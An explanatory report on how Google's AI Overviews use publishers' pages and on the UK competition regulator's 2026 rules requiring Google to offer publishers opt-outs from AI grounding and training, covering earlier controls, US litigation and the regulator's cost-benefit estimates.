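# Google's "huge engineering project" remark and the UK rules on opting out of AI Overviews

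## How Google's AI answers use web pages, and how the UK regulates Google Search

Google Search now shows AI-written answers as well as links, and Google builds those answers partly from other people's web pages. Many publishers want to keep their pages out of the answers without losing their place among the links. On 11 February 2026, Sulina Connal, who runs Google's news and books partnerships in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told publishers in London that new controls over these features were a "huge engineering project" (Tobitt, 2026, *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers*). Can a site leave Google's AI answers and stay in ordinary search, and how hard is it to build controls that allow this?

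### From Googlebot's visit to an AI Overview

Suppose a regional newspaper in Kent publishes an article explaining when a new hosepipe ban starts, who may still water what, and how large the fine is. Googlebot, the program that fetches web pages for Google Search, visits the site and downloads the text and pictures, a stage Google calls crawling. In the next stage, indexing, Google analyses the page to work out what it is about and whether it duplicates another page, then stores the result in its index, the database from which it answers searches. The last stage, serving, begins when somebody types a query.

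Google told the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, that its index holds between 20 and 30 billion websites and hundreds of billions of pages, according to the CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025). Besides crawling the web, Google gets material through licences, data feeds from news publishers and others, and user reviews.

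When a reader in Maidstone searches for "hosepipe ban Kent", Google's systems interpret the query, score the stored pages for relevance and quality, and list them in order. The newspaper's article appears as a link with a snippet, the short text under the headline that helps the reader decide whether to click. Google already uses machine learning for part of this work, and told the CMA that it had used such technology in Search for at least a decade. Because AI helps rank even the ordinary links, an opt-out from "AI" in Google Search has to cover only some uses of AI.

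An AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google usually places above those links, starts from the same index. If the reader asks whether she may use a watering can on her tomatoes during the ban, a language model generates related queries, perhaps "hosepipe ban exemptions" and "hosepipe ban fine". Google calls this step query fan-out in its guide for site owners. Search's ordinary ranking systems then retrieve pages from the index, Google's AI systems compose an answer from their contents, and Google shows the answer with links to supporting pages. The Kent article can be one of the sources if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show a snippet of it. The newspaper must also not have opted out through a setting that Google introduced in 2026.

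Google thus needs no separate AI crawler to use the article in the AI Overview. According to the CMA's *Consultation* (2026), Google uses the content Googlebot collects for ordinary listings, AI answers in Search, AI products outside Search and the development of the models behind them. A newspaper that blocks Googlebot to keep its articles out of the AI answers also loses its ordinary listings, and the page tags that publishers could use before 2026 had drawbacks too. Few news sites can do without links from Google Search. In data from 13 responses by news and press publishers, the CMA found that Google Search supplied 37% of online referrals, more than all other third-party sources together.

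### Grounding, training and fine-tuning

Google used the hosepipe article for grounding, which means giving a model retrieved pages when a question is asked so that its answer draws on them. Google described this process to the CMA for its Gemini assistant, a chatbot separate from Search. The system typically generates a query and sends it to Google Search, and the assistant takes the results into account when producing and validating its reply. The reply is new text, and Google said its models "do not operate as databases or retrieval systems".

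Training happens earlier and doesn't depend on anyone asking a question. A developer runs very large amounts of text through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. If the Kent article is in that text, it slightly changes the parameters, as do a vast number of other pages. Afterwards, the parameters may reflect something about how hosepipe bans work or how newspapers write about them, but the model has no separate file on the subject.

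Fine-tuning is further, narrower training of an existing model. For example, Google might train a general model on questions paired with good short summaries so that it writes better AI Overviews. The CMA treats fine-tuning as a form of training. For a publisher, the difference between training and fine-tuning matters less than the difference between either of them and grounding.

Content is easier to withdraw from grounding than from training. Google gathers the sources for each AI answer afresh, so a page withdrawn from grounding can drop out of later answers. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google confirmed that it could keep withheld content out of later fine-tuning of the models that only write AI answers in Search, but that it could not feasibly remove content it had already added to them. A newspaper can therefore be absent from the AI Overview about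 its local hosepipe ban and still have helped train the model that wrote it.

Google distinguishes the same uses in its help for site owners, and adds that Search may still use a site's text to understand the language of queries and web pages generally, even after the site opts out of AI answers. Saying that a site has "opted out of Google's AI" therefore doesn't specify which of these uses has stopped.

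### Where the AI answers appear

AI Overviews reached UK users in 2024. Users cannot turn them off, as Google explains in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, but they can choose a "Web" filter after a search to see only text links. Google opened AI Mode to UK users in July 2025. This part of Search gives longer, conversational answers. When Google's systems assign low confidence to an AI response, AI Mode shows web results instead.

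AI Overviews also appear in Discover, a feed of links where Google treats the user's interests as the query. Google can therefore show an AI summary of a publisher's work to people who haven't searched for anything.

In June 2026, Google reported in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than one billion. Google told the CMA that the two increasingly work as "a unified experience", and gave this as one reason for treating them together.

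### Strategic market status

The CMA's power to regulate Google Search comes from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules for digital markets took effect on 1 January 2025. The Act allows the CMA to write rules for an individual technology firm only after designating that firm as having strategic market status (SMS) in a particular digital activity linked to the UK.

To meet the threshold, the firm must turn over more than £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide. It must also have substantial and entrenched market power, which the CMA has to judge by looking at least five years ahead, and a position of strategic significance. The CMA's *Summary of digital markets competition regime guidance* (2024) lists four ways to meet that last condition, any one of which is enough: the firm is very large in the activity, many other firms depend on it, it can extend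 its power into other activities, or it has substantial influence over how other firms behave.

Google easily met the turnover test, since its parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of $350 billion for 2024. On market power, the CMA found that Google had handled more than 90% of UK searches on traditional search engines for at least 15 years, while Bing, the next largest, had less than 5%. More than 200,000 firms in the UK together spent over £10 billion on Google search advertising in a year.

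ChatGPT and its rivals complicated the forecast. The CMA estimated that five AI assistants, including Google's own, together received between 5% and 10% as many queries as Google Search, counting queries of every kind. It accepted that use of these assistants was growing and that the effects were uncertain. But it judged that Google was well placed to respond, partly because Google could add generative AI to a search engine that people already used.

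The CMA designated Google on 10 October 2025, nearly nine months after opening the investigation. The designation runs from 11 October 2025 to 10 October 2030 unless the CMA revokes or extends it. Some trade reports, including PPC Land's *CMA designates Google with strategic market status following investigation*, wrongly give the designation date as 30 September, but the CMA's *SMS Decision Notice* is dated 10 October.

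The CMA wrote that its decision to designate Google "does not find or assume wrongdoing". The designation did not by itself require Google to change anything for publishers, but it allowed the CMA to impose rules that would.

It covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, as well as Discover, the "Top Stories" box and the "News" tab. Google did not contest the inclusion of its AI features. It told the CMA that AI Overviews "are not a separable service" and that both features were deeply embedded in the infrastructure of Search, which also supported regulating them as part of Search. Raptive, a company that responded to the CMA's first consultation, said Google Search had become two products with a common interface, one that directed people to web pages and one that answered their questions itself. If Google's account is right, removing a site from the AI features alone could take a lot of work, as Connal's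 remark suggests.

The designation does not cover the Gemini assistant. Gemini uses Google Search for only a minority of prompts and combines the results with other inputs, and people use it for writing and coding as well as for finding information. The CMA found the evidence mixed and the market young, and left the assistant out for now, over the objections of several publishers. However, the Act allows the CMA to stop a designated firm from using its power in one activity to gain an advantage in another, so a rule about pages that Google collects for Search can also cover how Google uses those pages elsewhere, including in Gemini.

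### What a conduct requirement must satisfy

The rules are called conduct requirements. Each is binding and sets out how one designated firm must behave in relation to the designated activity. The CMA proposed one of these, the publisher requirement, on 28 January 2026 and imposed it on 3 June 2026.

The CMA's *Google's general search services* (2026) explains that a conduct requirement under the Act must serve at least one of three objectives: that the firm deals fairly with users, that users can choose freely between its services and those of other firms, or that users have the information they need to understand the service and decide whether and how to use it. "Users" here includes publishers. The requirement must also be one of the types listed in the Act, and the CMA must consult the public and consider the likely benefits for consumers before imposing it.

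When the CMA designs a requirement, it considers the requirement's aim, effectiveness and proportionality. The aim of an opt-out from AI answers might be to give publishers a real choice about how Google uses their pages. Its effectiveness depends on its design. For instance, a switch that applies only to a whole website may be of little use to a newspaper that wants to keep its investigations out of AI answers but leave its weather page available to them.

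To be proportionate, a requirement must achieve its aim, be no more onerous than necessary, be the least onerous of any equally effective options the CMA has identified, and not have disadvantages out of proportion to its aim. The CMA usually weighs the overall size of these effects without trying to put exact figures on them.

Engineering difficulty matters legally here because a firm has a good argument against a design if it can show that another works equally well and is far less burdensome. Connal spoke on 11 February, halfway through a consultation that closed on the 25th, so Google had a reason to stress the difficulty of the work. This doesn't show that Google invented the difficulty, but it is a reason to check the remark against what Google told the regulator and what it later built.

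The CMA can fine a firm up to 10% of its global annual turnover for breaking a conduct requirement, and private claims are also possible, as the law firm Bristows explains in *DMCC Act the new digital markets competition regime for SMS firms*. Based on Alphabet's 2024 revenue, the maximum fine would be about $35 billion.

Google can appeal a fine on its merits to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. If it challenges the requirement itself, the tribunal applies judicial review principles, according to Macfarlanes' *A new regime to regulate digital markets in the UK* (2025), so it considers whether the CMA's decision was lawful without reconsidering all the facts. Google's best chance to argue that the CMA has underestimated the engineering work is therefore before the decision.

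## The opt-outs publishers had before 2026

Before 2026, publishers had three main ways to limit how Google's AI products used their pages: noindex, nosnippet and Google-Extended. Each blocks different uses, but no combination of them removed a page from AI Overviews without also changing its ordinary listing.

### noindex

A page with a noindex rule doesn't appear in Google Search at all. The Kent newspaper would put the rule in a robots meta tag, a line of the page's code that visitors don't see. A PDF can't contain this tag, so the newspaper's server would send the rule with the file in a header called X-Robots-Tag. According to Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications*, both methods work page by page, so the newspaper could remove the hosepipe article from Search and leave everything else there.

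This opt-out removes the article from Google Search's links as well as from AI Overviews, so the newspaper loses every reader whom Google Search would have sent to the article.

Googlebot also has to visit a page to read its noindex rule. The rule has no effect if the site owner blocks Googlebot from the page with robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers may fetch which parts of a site. A newly added rule has no effect until Googlebot returns, which can take from several days to several months, according to Google's *AI features and your website*. The same delay applies to nosnippet. A publisher who needs a page hidden sooner can hide it temporarily through Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners.

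### nosnippet

nosnippet goes in the same places as noindex and is less drastic. Google keeps the link but shows no text or video preview with it, though a still image may remain. Google also stops using the page as a "direct input" for AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a publisher that sets nosnippet does get its page out of the AI answers. This commitment covers grounding. Google makes no such commitment about training.

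Publishers can also withhold part of a page. The max-snippet rule limits how many characters of the page Google may show and how many an AI Overview may use directly. The data-nosnippet attribute withholds single passages. Tobitt (2025) reports in *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping as price of appearing* that in November 2024 Google recommended nosnippet and data-nosnippet to publishers that wanted to stay out of AI Overviews.

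Suppose the Kent newspaper applies data-nosnippet to its list of exemptions and fines but not to the opening paragraph. Google can then use the opening paragraph in both search snippets and AI Overviews. The newspaper can choose how much text to make available, but it can't allow snippets of that text while keeping it out of AI Overviews.

With few exceptions, Google does not apply the snippet rules to structured data, the machine-readable labels that sites add to a page so that Google can display details such as a recipe's ingredients in a special format. Google can use this data even from inside a passage marked with data-nosnippet, so a recipe site that wants to withhold it has to remove the labels. The max-snippet limit also does not apply where a publisher has licensed its content to Google.

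How much a publisher loses by using nosnippet depends on how much traffic the snippet brings, and the best-known figure for this comes from Google itself. The CMA cited an experiment that Google described in a blog post of 7 February 2019, when it was pressing for changes to a proposed EU copyright directive. Google had shown some users search results with less detail from news publishers. The strictest version showed only web addresses and very short fragments of headlines, without preview images. A moderate version, with the publication title, the address and video thumbnails, still cut traffic to news publishers by 45%. Google added that many users went to non-news sites, social media and video sites instead, and that searches rose as people looked for other ways to find the information.

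The 45% figure was seven years old when the CMA used it, and Google ran the experiment before Search had any generative AI features. Google was also arguing against restrictions on what it could show, so a large loss helped its case. The experiment reduced the detail for news publishers as a group, whereas if the Kent newspaper set nosnippet today, its bare link would sit among rivals' links with full snippets, which could make its loss larger. But if an AI answer already takes many of the clicks, there may be less traffic left to lose by removing a snippet. The CMA considered the effect of the experiment's moderate version broadly similar to that of nosnippet. That seems fair as a rough comparison, but the figure doesn't predict the loss for any particular site in 2026.

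The direction of the effect is much less doubtful. The CMA thought nosnippet was likely to harm a page's ranking as well as its appeal to readers. It cited internal Google data on this but withheld the contents from the published document. It concluded that nosnippet did not give publishers an effective choice.

### Google-Extended

According to Search Engine Journal, Google introduced Google-Extended on 28 September 2023 to let sites decide whether to help improve Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini, and Vertex AI, its platform for businesses that build their own AI products. Sites set it in robots.txt, where it is listed by name like a crawler. Google's usual crawlers still fetch the page, and Google checks the setting when it decides what to do with the content. No crawler called Google-Extended exists, so server logs contain no visits from it.

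The CMA called this control less granular than the page tags because Google applies it when reading the robots.txt file, not on individual pages. A site can still use it for only some of its pages. Google's documentation includes an example of a site that withholds its archive directory but leaves one path inside it available. Google-Extended has no equivalent of data-nosnippet, which can apply to a single paragraph on a page.

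Sites can use Google-Extended to withhold their content from the training of future Gemini models for the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, and from grounding in those products. Google states that this does not affect whether a site appears in Search or where it ranks. Unlike the two page tags, then, the control has no drawback in Search, but it also does not keep a site's content out of AI Overviews.

It doesn't stop all training either. At a US court hearing in 2025, a Justice Department lawyer asked Eli Collins, a vice president at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, whether Google's search organisation could train Gemini on data that publishers had opted out of. "Correct – for use in search," Collins replied, as Tobitt reports.

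Publishers had trouble working out what Google-Extended covered. Google revised its description in April 2025 after they asked for more clarity, and Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation* covered the new wording on training and grounding. Nine months later the CMA still considered it unclear whether the setting applied to Google's other AI-generated content outside Search. In October 2026 Google announced that it intended to support a shared, machine-readable signal for preferences about AI training. On 24 November it published a separate page explaining what Google-Extended covers and how it works, according to its *Changelog*.

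### The missing control

The table shows what happens to a page under each control. "No stated effect" means Google makes no commitment about that use in its description of the control.

| Control | Ordinary link | Snippet | AI Overview | Gemini training | Gemini grounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| noindex | Removed | Removed | Removed | No stated effect | No stated effect |
| nosnippet | Stays | Removed | Removed | No stated effect | No stated effect |
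| Google-Extended | Stays | Stays | Stays | Blocked for future models | Blocked |

Publishers wanted to keep their links and snippets in search results while staying out of AI Overviews, but no control or combination of controls allows this. If the Kent newspaper uses nosnippet and Google-Extended together, it keeps its article out of the AI answers and Gemini, but its search listing still shows only a headline.

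Before 2026, publishers could use nosnippet to keep a page out of Google's AI features without losing its link in Search, but the page also lost its snippet. Critics have sometimes overlooked this option. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* says that a page could not leave the AI features without leaving Search. Foxglove, a UK legal non-profit, told the CMA that a publisher had to block Googlebot and so disappear from the results page. Few publishers could accept nosnippet if the loss of traffic was anywhere near Google's own figure, so the exaggeration makes little commercial difference. It matters more for the engineering question, because Google could already leave a page out of its AI answers while keeping it in its index and among its links, though it had not offered a way to do this without affecting the snippet.

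On 28 January 2026, Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* listed the existing tools and announced that the company was exploring a way for sites to "specifically opt out" of the AI features in Search. Google began testing one in June.

### The options Google considered in 2024

Google's staff had discussed such an opt-out almost two years earlier. In April 2024, a month before AI Overviews launched in the United States, Chetna Bindra, a director of product management at Google, prepared slides on how much control publishers should have. They became public in May 2025, as an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case over Google's search monopoly. Google's *Search (incl SGE) Publisher Controls* (2024) uses the earlier name of AI Overviews, Search Generative Experience or SGE, and sets out six options:

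1. Change nothing. Dissatisfied publishers could leave the index.
2. Build nothing new, but explain publicly that nosnippet affects more than display.
3. Let publishers exclude sections of a page from indexing, training and display.
4. Let publishers withdraw from features that answer a question directly on the results page, but keep their snippets and ranking.
5. Let publishers keep their content out of what SGE displays, while Google still uses it for training.
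6. Let publishers opt out of grounding for SGE.

Either of the last two options would have supplied most of what was missing. According to Tobitt, the slides labelled the first option "likely unstable" and the sixth a "hard red line".

Bindra recorded agreement on the second option, at least as a "holding position". Google would "silently update" its documentation and make clear that nosnippet did more than hide text. Staff were not to claim that nosnippet opted publishers out of training, because Google did not want to explain the differences between training for Gemini, for SGE and for its older search models. Bindra also recommended not telling publishers that it opted them out of grounding, "as this is evolving into a space for monetization", though she noted there might be some flexibility.

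On the slide, Bindra gave the remark about monetisation as a reason for not *describing* nosnippet as an opt-out from grounding, although press coverage treated it as Google's reason for refusing an opt-out. The remark still suggests that Google expected the right to ground answers in publishers' work to be worth money. Brooke Hartley Moy, who runs Infactory, a start-up that works with publishers, said that publishers had hoped to sell that right to AI companies and that Google's approach took away one of their bargaining chips.

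According to NDTV's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options In AI Search*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the slides also gave an engineering reason for not offering publishers a choice, namely that it would make training AI models in Search too complicated. A Google spokesperson responded that the document was "an early-stage list of options in an evolving space" and did not reflect feasibility or actual decisions.

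That reply is partly reasonable, because the slides don't show that the fifth or sixth option would have been easy to build. A product manager can list an option before any engineer has worked out how to build it. But Google's later actions closely match the second option. It offered publishers no new control over AI Overviews and directed them to nosnippet, and its documentation now describes nosnippet as affecting AI answers as well as display. Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at Raptive, which represents online creators, called the document "a little bit damning" because Google had known of a range of options and chosen the one that protected it most. At the least, the demand for a separate opt-out cannot have surprised Google in 2026.

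### The US court's decision

The case in which the slides appeared could have given American publishers an opt-out. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and in spring 2025 he heard arguments about remedies. The Justice Department asked him to make Google let publishers opt out, without penalty, of training for individual models and of individual generative AI products.

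Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, testified on 6 May 2025 that it would be very hard to let publishers join one generative AI feature and refuse another. A results page can have several of these features, she said, and Google doesn't build a separate model for each. If publishers had that choice, "every single feature on the page needs a different model". Google would have to buy more chips and other hardware, and would struggle to keep all these models efficient and fast.

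Her objection is strong against letting publishers opt out of training for each feature separately. If two features share a model that has learned from a newspaper's articles, both benefit from those articles. Her objection is weaker against an opt-out from grounding, since Google could leave a page out of an answer without building another model. The government had asked for both kinds of choice, which made its proposal easier to attack than the narrower request most publishers were making.

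Mehta rejected the proposal on 2 September 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), but he accepted much of the publishers' complaint. Digiday's *Media Briefing* reported that he described them as "caught between a rock and a hard place", with little choice but to let Google crawl their sites. Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, quoted his finding that they could not opt out of Google's use of their content to fine-tune its Search models or for display in AI Overviews. The finding was too broad about AI Overviews, which publishers could opt out of with nosnippet, but it agrees with Collins's testimony about fine-tuning.

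Mehta rejected the proposal for other reasons. The court had heard about Google's opt-outs but had "no testimony from a single publisher", and he wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". He also held that Google's treatment of publishers fell well outside the case. The government had proved that Google unlawfully protected its position in search, for example by paying Apple for default placement, and an opt-out from AI features would not undo that.

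Mehta therefore did not decide that an opt-out was impossible or too expensive. Danielle Coffey, president of the News/Media Alliance, a US trade body, still called the outcome a "no-win scenario" in which publishers had to give their content to Google's AI products to remain in Search. An unnamed media executive told Digiday that the judge had described the harm and then declined to fix it. The court settled the terms of the final judgment in a further *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), dated 5 December.

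The CMA was better placed on both points, because it could regulate Google without proving that the company had broken the law, and it had collected evidence directly from publishers.

### Complaints in Britain, the EU and the United States

On 30 June 2025, while Mehta was considering his decision, the Independent Publishers Alliance, the campaign group Movement for an Open Web and Foxglove filed antitrust complaints with the European Commission and the CMA. They objected to the lack of a workable opt-out from AI Overviews and alleged that publishers had lost more than a third of their traffic after the summaries appeared, according to PPC Land.

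The Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened a formal investigation on 9 December 2025 into whether Google had broken the competition rules by using publishers' content for AI without giving them appropriate compensation or a viable way to refuse. Because the investigation also covers payment, Google could offer a perfect opt-out and still face a claim for the content it had already used. The investigation was still under way in February 2026.

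In the United States, Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, brought its own antitrust lawsuit. In a private suit, a publisher can present its own evidence of harm, which Mehta had found missing. Google asked the court to dismiss the case. Penske replied on 12 February 2026, the day after Connal's talk in London, with a 56-page filing that cited projected losses of traffic and advertising revenue.

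The British complaint overlapped with the CMA's investigation of Google Search, which had begun in January 2025. When the CMA proposed its publisher requirement a year later, Foxglove welcomed it as the opt-out it had been urging since the previous June, and argued that it would put publishers on a more equal footing in negotiations over consent and payment. But Foxglove called the timetable "far too slow" and wanted temporary measures.

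Foxglove also doubted that Google would comply without outside checks. It pointed to France, where the competition authority fined Google €500 million in 2021 for failing to follow its 2020 orders in a dispute with press publishers. Foxglove therefore asked for external audits and for separate crawlers, so that publishers could see for themselves which Google product had taken their content. It claimed that Google had laid out a plan in 2024 to separate its AI crawler. If Foxglove meant Bindra's slides, it overstates them, because all six options concern what Google does with a page after fetching it, and none involves a second crawler.

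## What the UK regulator proposed in January 2026

On 28 January 2026, the CMA proposed its first four conduct requirements under the new regime. Three concerned the ranking of search results, people's choice of search engine and the transfer of their search data to other services. The fourth was the publisher conduct requirement, or Publisher CR. It would cover anyone who puts content on the web that people in the UK can find through Google, so a plumber with a website would count as a publisher, as would the Kent newspaper.

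### Choice, transparency and attribution

The first of three problems the CMA wanted to solve was a lack of choice. Websites had no realistic option but to let Googlebot in, and Google gave them too little say over how it used their pages. In the CMA's view, this limited what publishers could earn and gave Google material for its AI answers on terms that competitors could not match. Data from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, lent some support to the point about competitors. It suggested that sites used Google-Extended to withhold content from Gemini much less often than they withheld it from rival assistants. A few publishers told the CMA that they had not used Google-Extended partly because they weren't sure how it worked.

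Publishers also had too little information. Search Console combined the clicks from AI answers with those from the rest of Search, and Google did not tell the Kent newspaper how often its articles appeared in AI Overviews. The newspaper could not collect results pages automatically to check for itself, because Google's terms of service forbid it.

The remaining problem was attribution, or how accurately and prominently Google credits its sources. Readers need it to check an AI answer and publishers to gain recognition and clicks. The CMA acknowledged that Google had made progress, as the click-through rate for links inside AI Overviews more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2025. But it thought Google had too little incentive to keep improving as long as publishers could not withdraw their content.

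The CMA cited a randomised experiment by Google as evidence that this mattered commercially. Google found that people clicked through to websites less when an AI Overview appeared, but the published document leaves out the size of the fall.

### Controls over grounding and training

The draft had six numbered paragraphs, which would bind Google, and 15 interpretative notes, in which the CMA explained how it expected Google to comply. Google could depart from a note if it showed the CMA that its own approach met the rule. Several of the details that mattered most to publishers were only in the notes.

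The rule itself would require Google to give publishers "effective controls" over three uses of the pages it collects for Search: grounding the AI answers in Search, grounding AI services outside Search such as Gemini, and training those outside services. It did not specify what form the controls should take. Under the notes, Google could keep Google-Extended for services outside Search if it made any necessary changes and explained the setting's scope and exceptions. It would have to introduce a new control for AI Overviews and AI Mode that let publishers opt out individual directories and pages.

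If the Kent newspaper keeps its investigations in one directory (a folder in the site's web address), it could withdraw them all with one instruction. It could also withdraw the whole site. With a page-level control, it could withdraw a single article, for instance after an AI Overview had misreported the fine for breaking the hosepipe ban. The CMA expected page-level opt-outs to be useful where an error could damage a publisher's reputation, where summaries reduced clicks the most, or where a site's premium articles were not all in one directory.

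The CMA accepted that page-level opt-outs could cost more, because they would depart from the robots.txt standard. But it inferred that the cost was manageable because nosnippet already worked on individual pages. It did not ask for page-level opt-outs in Google-Extended, since publishers generally had less to lose by keeping all their content out of Gemini.

Because only the notes mentioned directories and pages, a switch that worked only for whole sites would not automatically have broken the rule. Google would have had to convince the CMA that such a switch was effective.

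The rule also required the controls to evolve with Google's AI products. In the notes, the CMA asked Google to define their scope by what a service does instead of listing products by name. The controls should cover any service that answers users' queries with a substantial amount of AI-written material drawn from publishers' content. Otherwise Google could launch a feature under a new name, and publishers wouldn't know whether their opt-out applied.

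### Ranking, display and other sources of content

The proposed rule would bar Google from keeping or introducing any ranking signal (a factor that helps determine a page's position) meant to push down content that a publisher had opted out. Google also could not display that content differently in the ordinary results. The notes said that sites must not lose their snippets, which would remove the main drawback of nosnippet.

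The ban on downranking depended on Google's purpose. The CMA accepted in the notes that Google might not be able to prevent every indirect effect of an opt-out on its ranking systems. Google had given the example of a site that leaves AI Overviews and so has fewer chances to attract clicks, which may affect its traffic. If the site's ranking then fell, Google would not have broken this part of the rule.

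The News/Media Alliance asked the CMA to add a test based on effects, according to MediaPost's *Roughing Up Google*. Publishers would find this test easier to use, because they can see a fall in their ranking but not the reason for it. The test could also make Google responsible for falls that it did not intend and could not have prevented.

The rule also barred Google from getting around an opt-out by acquiring the same content elsewhere. The example in the notes was paying another company to crawl the publisher's site. But the CMA considered it reasonable for Google to use open-source datasets whose makers had obtained the content legally. DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, called this an "overseas dataset loophole" and wanted the exception to cover only datasets whose makers had complied with UK copyright law. The objection has some merit, because "legally" could mean legally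 in a country with looser rules on copying.

### Information for publishers and credit in AI answers

Google would have to explain publicly how it used publishers' pages for training and grounding, both in Search and outside it. The explanation would have to cover some uses that publishers still could not refuse.

The rule required "clear and detailed metrics" on how people engaged with a publisher's content in Google's AI answers in Search. The notes listed impressions (how often the content appears in an AI answer), clicks on the links there, and the click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions). If the hosepipe article appeared in 5,000 AI answers and drew 100 clicks, its click-through rate would be 2%. Google would have to give each publisher its own figures, separate from those for ordinary results.

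The notes also included a request for data on the quality of clicks. Google had said in August 2025 that AI Overviews sent websites higher-quality traffic, meaning visitors more likely to do something valuable such as subscribe. Publishers told the CMA they had no accurate way to check this.

Several publishers wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google objected that individual features change over time and that it had not historically broken down its ordinary results this way. The CMA provisionally sided with Google because it was unclear what publishers would do with the extra detail, although one publisher had said it would adapt its content to what people looked for in each feature.

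On attribution, the rule required Google only to take "reasonable steps" to credit content sufficiently. According to the notes, this meant accurate credit and a clear way for readers to reach any page that contributed significantly to an answer. The CMA would weigh this against the user's experience, the look of the page and the diversity of sources. It did not prescribe where links should go or how they should look, although some publishers had asked for links at the top of the answer and one for a prominent logo. Google would also have to publish the steps it took to ensure and measure the factual accuracy of its AI answers.

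Some publishers wanted a way to report mistakes and get them corrected. Google already had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which received hundreds of thousands of responses a day worldwide, but the CMA noted that these did not give publishers a two-way channel. It still decided against requiring a complaints process, because Google would have to read and prioritise complaints from a potentially vast number of sites, about answers that can differ each time someone enters the same query. The CMA reasoned that a publisher could withdraw the affected page instead. That alternative is sensible only if publishers have a page-level control, which the binding rule did not mention.

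### What the CMA left out

The draft gave publishers no way to stop Google from fine-tuning the AI models in Search on their content. Google had argued that this use did not harm publishers and that an opt-out could damage their ranking. The CMA said it left out this control because AI answers in Search closely follow the pages retrieved for grounding, and publishers would be able to withhold those pages.

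That reasoning addresses the risk that an AI answer will replace a visit to the article, but it does less to address Google's advantage over rivals. Elsewhere in the same document, the CMA wrote that Google could develop its Search products more cheaply than competitors could because it trained on content that publishers had often supplied for ordinary search. By June the CMA had extended the rule to fine-tuning, according to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*.

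The draft also did not require Google to pay or negotiate with publishers. The CMA (2025) had identified fair payment and weak controls as separate issues the previous June. The CMA said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the draft, that it would wait 12 months to see what the first measures achieved before deciding whether to act on payment. The consultation document called the new controls an "important precondition" for addressing publishers' difficulty in negotiating reasonable terms.

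This order has a logic, since a publisher that can't refuse has little to bargain with. But refusal only helps a publisher in negotiations if Google would miss its content. The CMA found a low risk that opt-outs would make AI answers worse, partly because Google's index is so large that it probably contains substitutes for withdrawn pages. Those substitutes also weaken a publisher's bargaining position. Google could replace the hosepipe article with the water company's own page, whereas it might have to pay for an exclusive investigation. The CMA did expect Google to make deals with "key publishers", but that gives small publishers little assurance of getting one.

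### The estimate of costs and benefits

The CMA gave £40 million a year over five years as a reasonable upper bound on the direct cost to Google. The largest item was designing and building the new control for AI answers in Search. The published document omits the figure for that item, but it estimates that the transparency and attribution measures would cost no more than £3.5 million a year. Google had said the overall cost was inherently uncertain, but lower than that of running separate crawlers.

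At the upper bound, Google would spend £200 million over the five years. The average of £40 million a year is less than 0.02% of Alphabet's revenue in 2024. The estimate does not include what Google might lose by taking engineers off other work, which Google had asked the CMA to consider.

On the other side, the CMA calculated two benefits, shown here with the figures it started from.

| Benefit | Starting figure per year | Share supported | Result per year |
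| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue for UK web publishers | £3.5 billion to £9 billion | 0.2% | £6 million to £17 million |
| Value of web content to UK consumers | £33 billion to £121 billion, before adjustments | 0.2% | £26 million to £94 million |
| Total | | | £32 million to £111 million |

For the lower revenue figure, the CMA estimated that publishers received about £1.7 billion a year from open display advertising, the kind advertisers buy across many websites. It doubled this to allow for subscriptions and other income. For the higher figure, it took news publishers' 2023 digital advertising revenue of £592 million, doubled it in the same way, and scaled up the result, assuming that news accounts for about 13% of the relevant time people spend online.

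The consumer figure is an estimate of how much online content is worth to people beyond what they pay for it, taken from a 2014 working paper by Smaranda Pantea and Bertin Martens. The CMA counted only the 29% of online time that people spend outside the 12 largest platforms, adjusted for inflation, and assumed that the Publisher CR would support the viability of 0.2% of the content concerned. For both sets of results, it assumed no benefits in the first year and counted later benefits at slightly less than their full value, as is usual in government appraisals.

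Nobody had measured the 0.2%, but the CMA argued that it was a cautious assumption. Google Search, without Discover, supplied about 28% of news publishers' traffic, so supporting 0.2% of revenue would mean supporting about 0.7% of the traffic from Google. However, small changes to the assumption matter. For the benefits to match a cost of £40 million, the share would have to be 0.25% at the low valuation or 0.07% at the high valuation.

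More than four-fifths of the total benefit comes from the consumer calculation, which estimates the value of people's enjoyment of the web in general and contains no evidence about AI Overviews. The CMA described its figures as illustrative. It expected the benefits to exceed the costs because the £40 million cost was an upper bound and because it had left out gains such as stronger competition and the value of news to society. This judgement is reasonable, but the figures alone don't establish it.

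### Six months to comply

The rule would take effect within six months of the final decision, and Google would have to submit an implementation plan within the first month. Because publishers did not trust Google to run its controls as described, the CMA also wanted an independent third party to carry out the initial audit, although this would cost Google more than an internal one. The auditors would try to make opted-out content appear in AI answers. Google would then report every six months, partly in public, and tell the CMA how many publishers used the controls.

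This partly met Foxglove's wish for outside checks. The News/Media Alliance asked the CMA to cut the six months to three, and not to let Google delay meeting its obligations while industry groups worked on technical standards. The CMA eventually gave Google nine months.

### Google's statement and the publishers' response

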